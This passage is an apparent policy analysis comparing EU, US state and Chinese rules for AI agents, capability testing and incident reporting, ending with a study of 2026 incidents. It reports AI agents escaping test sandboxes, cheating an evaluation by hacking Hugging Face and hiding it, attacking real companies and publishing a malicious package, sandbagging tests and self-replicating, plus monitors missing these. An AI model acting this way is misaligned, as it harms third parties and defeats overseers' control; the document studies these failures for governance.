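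Lagodinsky's worry would be more serious in China, where the Interim Measures refer to text, images, audio and video. The EU definition covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and the words "such as" leave that list open. An agent's decision to pay for a hotel room fits the EU wording much more easily.

But most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that classification depends on factors such as purpose and field of use, not on whether the system is an agent. Many agents that can spend real money fall outside that category. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later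 version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Shopkeeping isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness would apply to neither machine.

Agents outside the high-risk tier must still obey the Act's bans, including the one on harmful manipulation. Their other duties under the Act are mostly about disclosure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content and disclosing deepfakes. An agent that communicates only with another machine does not have to disclose that it is AI, according to the industry body AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. The travel agent would therefore have to identify itself to its customer but not to the hotel's booking system, and disclosure would not recover the money.

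It is also hard to determine the purpose of software that can do almost anything. In one expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% didn't fit clearly into a risk category. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would help by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials indicate that people could foreseeably use the system for high-risk purposes.

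Under another clause, a customer who changes an agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal role, and the original company must help with documentation and testing. The original company is exempt from helping if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for such a use. Companies thus have two reasons to write a careful exclusion and much less reason to check whether customers respect it.

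High-risk agents will face more demanding rules once the duties start. Article 14 requires providers to design for human oversight, including, where appropriate, a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that an agent always has a safe state to return to, particularly after irreversible actions. They also find that responsibility weakens further down the supply chain. The provider must build in or specify oversight measures, but the organisation using the agent has only a general duty to follow instructions, monitor the system and assign competent staff. That organisation is not clearly obliged to set up a complex oversight process, although it is closest to what the agent does.

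Europe has no pass mark for any of this. Levy and Perl (2026) complain in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers, whereas aviation requires the chance of failure in a critical function such as flight control to be at most one in a billion per hour. Their complaint somewhat overlooks China's content standard, which contains many numbers, although they measure text.

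Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and the model. If a travel company builds a booking agent on a rented model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, so an investigation into one bad booking could need both. The office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025. METR, a private organisation that focuses on testing what advanced models can do as agents, had 30 staff for that work alone.

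### The American order and its withdrawal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 placed one firm duty on developers, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry. Companies building the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which experts tried to find dangerous behaviour. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European one, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

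The order anticipated some later concerns. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included models that could evade human control through deception. Its reporting duty also applied to companies that were still training a model or only planned to, so officials could get information about systems before release, but the order gave them no power to stop a launch.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how Executive Order 14179 then redirected policy towards American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. No federal reporting duty replaced the revoked order. The rule was quick to write and to cancel because a president had created it without Congress.

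### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar design.

| Law | What the company publishes | What it reports | Independent audit | Start |
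| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Every year from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

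New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

These requirements are meant to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the control of its developer or user. It also counts if a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition therefore covers autonomous action, which China's Interim Measures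 never mention.

SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York lawmakers revised the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, including the provisions on internal use. An Illinois auditor will probably examine the same commitments, since a company is unlikely to write a different framework for each state.

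One category of incident that developers must report under SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore learn of a warning sign before anyone is hurt, provided the developer notices the deception.

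These laws deal with autonomy only where it could contribute to a disaster, and leave ordinary agents' everyday mistakes to contract, consumer and liability law. The travel chatbot's owner is too small to be covered, and a wasted hotel payment is about one ten-millionth of the $1 billion threshold. An office agent that removes an approval step would not be covered either, unless the step protected against enormous harm.

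The companies also write their own frameworks. California can fine a developer for breaking its published promises, but the state does not set how safe those promises must be. Illinois's auditors will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, though a company with a weak framework could still pass the audit.

### Labels and deepfakes moved faster

Rules about content met fewer setbacks in the same years. In Europe, duties to identify chatbots, label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The only extension was short, giving providers until 2 December 2026 to put the machine-readable marks in place.

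The amending law that delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by sixteen months also added a new content rule, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they were in force by 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the proposal, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

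The United States shows a similar contrast at the federal level. Levy and Perl state that Congress had enacted no binding AI legislation by early 2026, but this overlooks the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. California's AI Transparency Act (2024) requires large providers to embed hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text, so it would not even require marks in the travel chatbot's messages.

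This is probably partly because a legislator can describe a fake nude in one sentence and nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, while nobody has an equally short description of an agent exceeding its authority. The EU's delay had a related cause. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing what was required.

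### What lawmakers kept and what they wrote afresh

Europe kept most of its original law. Its definition of an AI system covers agents, and older product safety procedures, such as conformity checks, market inspections and recalls, still apply to high-risk systems. Lawmakers wrote the chapter on models from scratch, and the Code then filled gaps in it, for example by adding tests of models as agents and attention to what happens at run time. The law still handles agents poorly where it relies on a system's intended purpose.

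In America, the 2023 order is no longer law, but SB 53 retains its 10²⁶ threshold and, like the order, addresses developers' own safety tests and the risk of models deceiving their overseers. Public frameworks, incident deadlines and audits are new legal duties, although leading companies had already promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Neither the European model rules nor the state laws took much from content control.

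New York has opened a register like China's, but for large frontier developers, so it lists a few companies instead of thousands of products. Such a list makes important developers much easier to find, provided they are on it. Chinese officials had DeepSeek on file early, but its V3 model would not have put it on a register with New York's terms, because training V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

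## Can testing for banned content become testing for dangerous capabilities?

California and New York require large developers to write safety frameworks, but neither state examines models before release. Chinese officials do, though mainly for banned content. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue that China could combine the two approaches. A company would get its filing number only if it had adopted a frontier safety framework and its model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. This is probably the strongest case for transfer, because China could add the new tests without creating a new institution.

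### Adding to the filing procedure

The content standard, GB/T 45654-2025, already requires providers to keep certain documents and pass certain assessments before launch. Zhang and colleagues would add the safety framework to the required documents, with several thresholds above the model's current level. They would also add an assessment, which could be Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of frontier-risk tests. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at fixed ones.

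Officials hold companies to the standard's numerical pass marks, but these marks measure how often a model's answers contain something on a list of banned content. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the marks as a sign that officials are willing to set standards based on capability.

Companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises, which is a reason to make the framework compulsory. Of the 20 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, none from a Chinese developer. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, yet Concordia AI found that only three of 13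 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Companies can also drop commitments they have published, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

### Four phases of an emergency

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A separate law divides emergency handling into four phases, and in September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that apply those phases to generative AI services. The table lists the guidelines' recommendations for providers, as AI Safety in China summarises them, beside some of the additions that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

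| Phase | What the guidelines ask for | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and preparedness | Response teams, training and drills | Safety frameworks with capability thresholds |
| Monitoring and early warning | Real-time monitoring of inputs, outputs and traffic | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and checks of computing centres for AI copying itself |
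| Response and rescue | Suspending or retraining the service, and reporting to regulators | Restricting a dangerous model inside the company as well |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audits and updated manuals | Investigations that assign no blame, and exercises based on near misses |

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with two kinds of threshold, called yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a company whose model approaches it adds protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is a model "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

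In the first phase, the company would predict how close its next model will come to the yellow line and decide in advance how to respond, such as by filtering requests more strictly or better protecting the model's parameters against theft. In the second, it would test the model repeatedly during development and after release. The framework suggests WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. If the company found that the released model was helping someone obtain a harmful agent, it would restrict access and tell the authorities. It would then work out why its tests had missed the risk and correct them.

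Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety frameworks mainly serve the first two phases. TC260's guidelines cover all four, but for other kinds of emergency. They give large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level of incident, and never mention loss of control. AI Safety in China still expects the reporting channels and response teams to be useful for more dangerous incidents later. That seems right, since a company that has never practised suspending a service will probably do it badly in a crisis.

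The third phase works poorly for models whose parameters anyone can download because, as with a recall, the developer can't reach every copy. TC260 notes in its 2026 framework that people can also remove or bypass such models' safety mechanisms. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before release, and it depends heavily on the quality of the test.

### Why a capability test is harder

The existing content test samples a model's answers and checks them against a list. If 10% of a model's answers contain something on the list, then a sample of 1,000 answers will usually give a figure within about two percentage points of the truth:

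1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

So an assessor can learn fairly precisely how the model answers questions of that kind.

A capability test has to find the most that a determined user could get out of a system, and an average is a poor measure of that. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten would reach the 90% pass mark if it were scored like the content test, but a user who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying until one does.

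A run of failures is also hard to interpret. If evaluators try a task 100 times and the model never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That limit holds only for the prompts and tools they used, and an attacker may have better ones. Evaluators therefore have to work as an attacker would, giving the model tools, letting it plan over many steps and improving their instructions when it fails. They call this elicitation, and it has no obvious stopping point.

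Another difficulty is that refusing to answer a banned question counts as success in a content test, but a refusal in a capability test hides what the evaluators want to know. A model that declines to write attack code may still be able to write it. The CAC tests models with their moderation filters switched off, which helps a little but does not remove the refusals they learned in training.

A model that detects it is being tested can distort the result. It might pass a content test by giving cleaner answers than usual, or pass a capability test by performing worse than it could. Officials can check for the first problem by reading the service's ordinary answers after launch, but they have no equally safe way to discover a hidden ability to attack a power grid. TC260 accepts that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

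The two tests also call for different responses to a bad result. A company whose chatbot produces banned content can adjust the model and submit it again. But extensive knowledge of biology isn't a defect in a model, and removing it could make the model useless to medical researchers. It usually makes more sense to match the safeguards to the capability, which is why Zhang and colleagues pair the tests with a safety framework. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that can't be decided by checking the model against a list of 31 risks.

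The testing methods are still unsettled. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed system evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure places to run evaluations among its research topics.

### What Chinese evaluators have tested

Some Chinese institutions already do this work. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to AI Safety in China.

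When CAICT tested the models on generating code from written requests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

This was already more than a content test, because the result depended on whether the code worked. But the 32.7% reflects both the models' skill at writing attacks and their willingness to write them, which a regulator would need to separate. Better refusal training could lower the figure without reducing the skill, and because these are open models, a user could then remove the refusals.

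CAICT also found that Chinese and foreign evaluations use overlapping methods, but that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, and foreign tests more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. Much of the technical skill could therefore carry over to testing for dangerous capabilities, though most of the questions would have to change. However, the CAC runs the filing procedure, so CAICT's ratings don't decide whether a model can launch.

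A July 2026 biosecurity study illustrates what a thorough capability test involves. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University set up 11 commercial models as agents, with publicly available tools and a user with no biochemistry training. According to *China Science Daily*'s *敲响警钟* (2026), all 11 completed a planning step that could weaken an existing biosecurity safeguard. The researchers then used harmless stand-ins in a controlled laboratory to test whether the plans would physically work. They urged developers to include high-risk biological tasks in their pre-deployment evaluations.

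A provincial internet office couldn't run a test like that, but it may not have to. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties. The CAC could accept results from a few approved laboratories, but the few teams with the right skills could not examine all of the more than a thousand services on the filing list.

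Other Chinese tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models into situations that might prompt an agent to copy itself, such as a cut to its computing resources. More than half tended towards what the researchers called "uncontrolled self-replication". A safety framework needs both measurements, because a model may be able to copy itself but never try, or may try and fail.

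Capability results also go out of date quickly. *PACEbench*, a 2025 study by Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, found that none of seven frontier models could get past real cyber defences, and concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The obstacles were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a regulator relying on the earlier conclusion would have had little warning of the later incident.

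### Which dangers officials put first

The CAC is unlikely to devote scarce expertise to these tests unless officials consider the dangers urgent. In November 2025 CAICT ranked AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over highly general AI medium-to-low priority, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

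Other official documents had treated the danger more seriously. TC260 said in its first safety framework, in 2024, that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models.

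The tone changed in 2026. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official in the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). One was that extreme loss-of-control risks were emerging. As evidence Wang cited recent safety evaluations in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also said that the danger was moving from harmful content to autonomous action, and that AI was making it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics.

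By CAICT's own criteria, incidents like these should raise loss of control in the ranking because they make it look more likely. But they fall well short of the scenario CAICT had in mind, in which a far more general system develops self-awareness and escapes permanently. The two statements also come from different bodies, so they don't reliably show a change in view over time. Still, Wang's statement matters more here than a think tank's ranking because Wang speaks for the agency that runs the filing procedure.

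Two weeks later, TC260's framework called for research into agreed principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. On 15 September, a journalist asked how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson gave only a general answer about preventing misuse and pointed to the new framework, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026).

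The starkest warning came in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing development.

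The essay also argues that traditional technical assessments can't readily predict the limits of advanced agents. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the present tests are not enough, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from the tests they would add.

### Starting before the tests are good

Zhang and colleagues admit that their proposal depends on good evaluations, suitable thresholds and honest companies, and that it may miss dangers nobody has foreseen. Even so, there is a case for China to start now rather than wait for the science to improve, because building a procedure that companies actually follow takes years, much longer than replacing a poor test.

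Even a crude test could help them decide which models to examine closely. Suppose 100 models go through the filing procedure and ten of them have a dangerous capability. The test flags four of those ten, and wrongly flags five of the other 90. Experts can then concentrate on nine models, nearly half of them dangerous, instead of 100. But six of the 91 models that pass are also dangerous. That is about 6.6%, down from 10% before the test, but passing would still be a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe.

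This suggests that regulators should ask companies for test results before setting a pass mark. Companies would run the tests and report their scores, and an approved laboratory would examine any model near a yellow line. Setting a pass mark early would encourage developers to train for the test, which can raise a score without making a model safer. Confidential reporting would also give regulators results that companies now keep to themselves. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not published the results.

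Some Chinese developers seem willing to take precautions voluntarily. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and new limits on cyber offence in Kimi the following month. A filing requirement would extend such precautions to competitors that would otherwise skip them to save time.

The reply is less convincing about when the test is required. A safety framework is supposed to guide decisions during training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts writing in *Science* say China's rules also exempt the open release of models, though they recommend more caution for frontier models. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous model's parameters without ever having to take the test. Most large developers also run a public chatbot, so they would have to take it eventually,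 but possibly after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

Officials may also need clearer power to act on a bad test result. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. TC260 could add capability tests to its standards without a new law, but one would probably be needed to require those tests before a company publishes a model's parameters or uses the model internally.

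## Would the early rules have caught the agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, a model OpenAI had built only for internal research helped break into another company's systems. A Chinese developer could have built and tested the same model without filing anything, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts research and internal use. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed intrusions by their own models, so the early rules can be checked against real cases.

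### What the agents did

Between May and July, OpenAI trained and tested agents on cybersecurity. The agents got around the limits on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that the company meant to keep separate, and entered parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

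Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had run them without the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure their maximum capabilities.

Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face initially disclosed limited damage, and Scientific American reports that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

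OpenAI had earlier warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Meta and Google confirmed similar events, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout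 by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Anthropic's second explanation

In all four Anthropic tests, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed the package.

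In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September the company published a longer assessment that revised this explanation. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier steps of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the target was real.

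Anthropic now says that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. But it also found that each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to conceal its actions. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication.

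The revision shows a risk in any rule that relies on companies' own reports. Anthropic's first account was wrong about whether the model was at fault as well as the setup, and a report due within 15 days would have contained that error. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### Applying the early instruments

If a Chinese developer had run OpenAI's tests, the Interim Measures and the filing rules would have been the relevant law. The table shows how each early instrument would have worked in that case. The last two columns assume that officials had somehow applied the instrument to the prototype.

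| Instrument | Did it apply? | Would it have shown the danger? | Would it have prompted a response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content test | No, because the company did not offer the prototype to the public | No, because it samples answers and the harm lay in actions | No, since a model could pass it and still attack |
| Filing | No, for the same reason | Hardly, because the forms don't ask what an agent can reach | Only afterwards, by giving officials a contact |
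| Labelling | No, because the agents produced nothing for an audience | No | No |
| Security assessment before launch | No, because the company planned no launch | Perhaps, if assessors had added long tasks with tools | Possibly a refusal to let the model launch, which would not have stopped a test |

Scope is the most obvious problem, since every instrument fails in the first column, but widening the scope would not have been enough. If lawmakers had deleted the research exemption and changed nothing else, the developer would have had to ask the model 2,000 questions about banned content, which would not have tested whether it could break into servers.

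Content filters do better than the content test. Anthropic checked its own incidents against the classifiers shipped with a later model, Claude Fable 5, and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. These classifiers detect hacking rather than banned speech, but they are the same kind of tool. The testers had deliberately left such safeguards off, because a test with the filters running measures the filters as well as the model. CAC officials switch off a chatbot's moderation filters for much the same reason, but doing so is less dangerous because a chatbot can only produce text.

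Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Assessments before launch can themselves cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations that the company regularly runs before release, and regulators want more companies to do this sort of testing. If China made capability tests a condition of filing, as Zhang and colleagues propose, more developers would run strong models with their safeguards off. A rule requiring these tests would therefore also need to require containment measures, such as checks on network isolation before each run and a named person with authority to stop it.

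Moving the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A model that never launches

OpenAI presented the prototype's status as reassuring, telling the public that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. But rules that begin at release would not trigger any examination by outsiders of a prototype that is never released.

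More models may end up in that position. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that both have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

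If the companies did keep such models internal, rules like the Interim Measures would apply fully to their weaker models but not at all to their strongest ones. This could happen even if no company were trying to evade the law, since companies could withhold the models as a precaution.

The exemption is reasonable in that most research harms nobody, and a model with no public users can't help a stranger write malware. The second reason assumes that harm comes through users, which was a fair assumption about chatbots in 2023. But the agents at OpenAI could cause harm without a user once they had a task and a route to the internet. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) therefore argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

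China's standards committee, TC260, has moved some way in this direction. Its 2026 framework includes safety guidance for research and development, which the Interim Measures leave out. It also warns that when a model's behavioural limits, isolation and monitoring are all weak, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations. That describes OpenAI's situation fairly well, but the framework is voluntary.

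### Would the newer duties have worked?

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when the incidents happened. All three define a reportable incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach under any of them. Three of the four categories require actual harm, which leaves only the one about a model deceiving its developer. That category has three conditions:

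- **Deception.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.
- **A setting other than a test designed to produce the deception.** They thought the breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill.
- **Materially greater catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and cost little compared with the disasters the law describes.

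The UN panel later strengthened the case on deception by finding that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met is still debatable. Anthropic's incidents fit the category less well, because Claude concealed nothing. Mythos 5's attack on real systems may therefore not be reportable, even though Anthropic considers it a serious case of misalignment.

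A broader trigger could have made a difference. If the law had required a report whenever an agent left its test environment, with California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report what its team saw in late May by mid-June, a month before Hugging Face's announcement. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar rule. They would require reports on events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as cyber offence, or that reveal a failure of safety or security, even without proof of deception or harm.

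It is less clear that officials would have acted on such a report. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An official could learn that an agent had reached the internet without learning how it got out or whether the test was still running. OpenAI's staff had much more information in June and let the evaluation continue.

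SB 53's duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use comes closest to covering what happened, because it doesn't depend on a release. But the company writes the assessment. If the people watching the agents thought the evaluation could go on, a summary from that month could well have reflected the same judgment. Arnold and Llerena point out that such duties can also give a company a reason to assess risks less thoroughly, if it must report only what its assessments find and the law sets no minimum for them. They also find that some state laws restrict officials from sharing this information, even though the federal government is the most likely to act on a national security risk.

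LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, but questions how far the Act requires such reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Serious harm to property is probably the nearest match, though a lawyer could dispute it. Constantin adds that the reporting rules may not cover the prototype, which carried out most of the breach. The breach also came weeks before the AI Office could enforce these rules, so the case is limited evidence of how the office will use its powers.

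Even a well-informed regulator would have had to decide when to step in. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's on-call staff had considered stopping the evaluation and chosen not to.

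### An ordinary security failure?

Some critics reject the idea that these incidents call for new rules about agents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and that 30-year-old cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, does not think the system went rogue. The test was meant to make it break into things, and he sees OpenAI's sloppiness as the real issue.

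Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced norms will predictably take a harmful shortcut, and that the company chose those conditions. In their view, saying that agents "cheat" or "try" shifts the blame from the company to its software. They consider liability for corporate misbehaviour sufficient grounds for action, without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

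Public bodies have opened inquiries under general law, without having to wait for a law about agents. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general acting together, as well as separate ones in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana.

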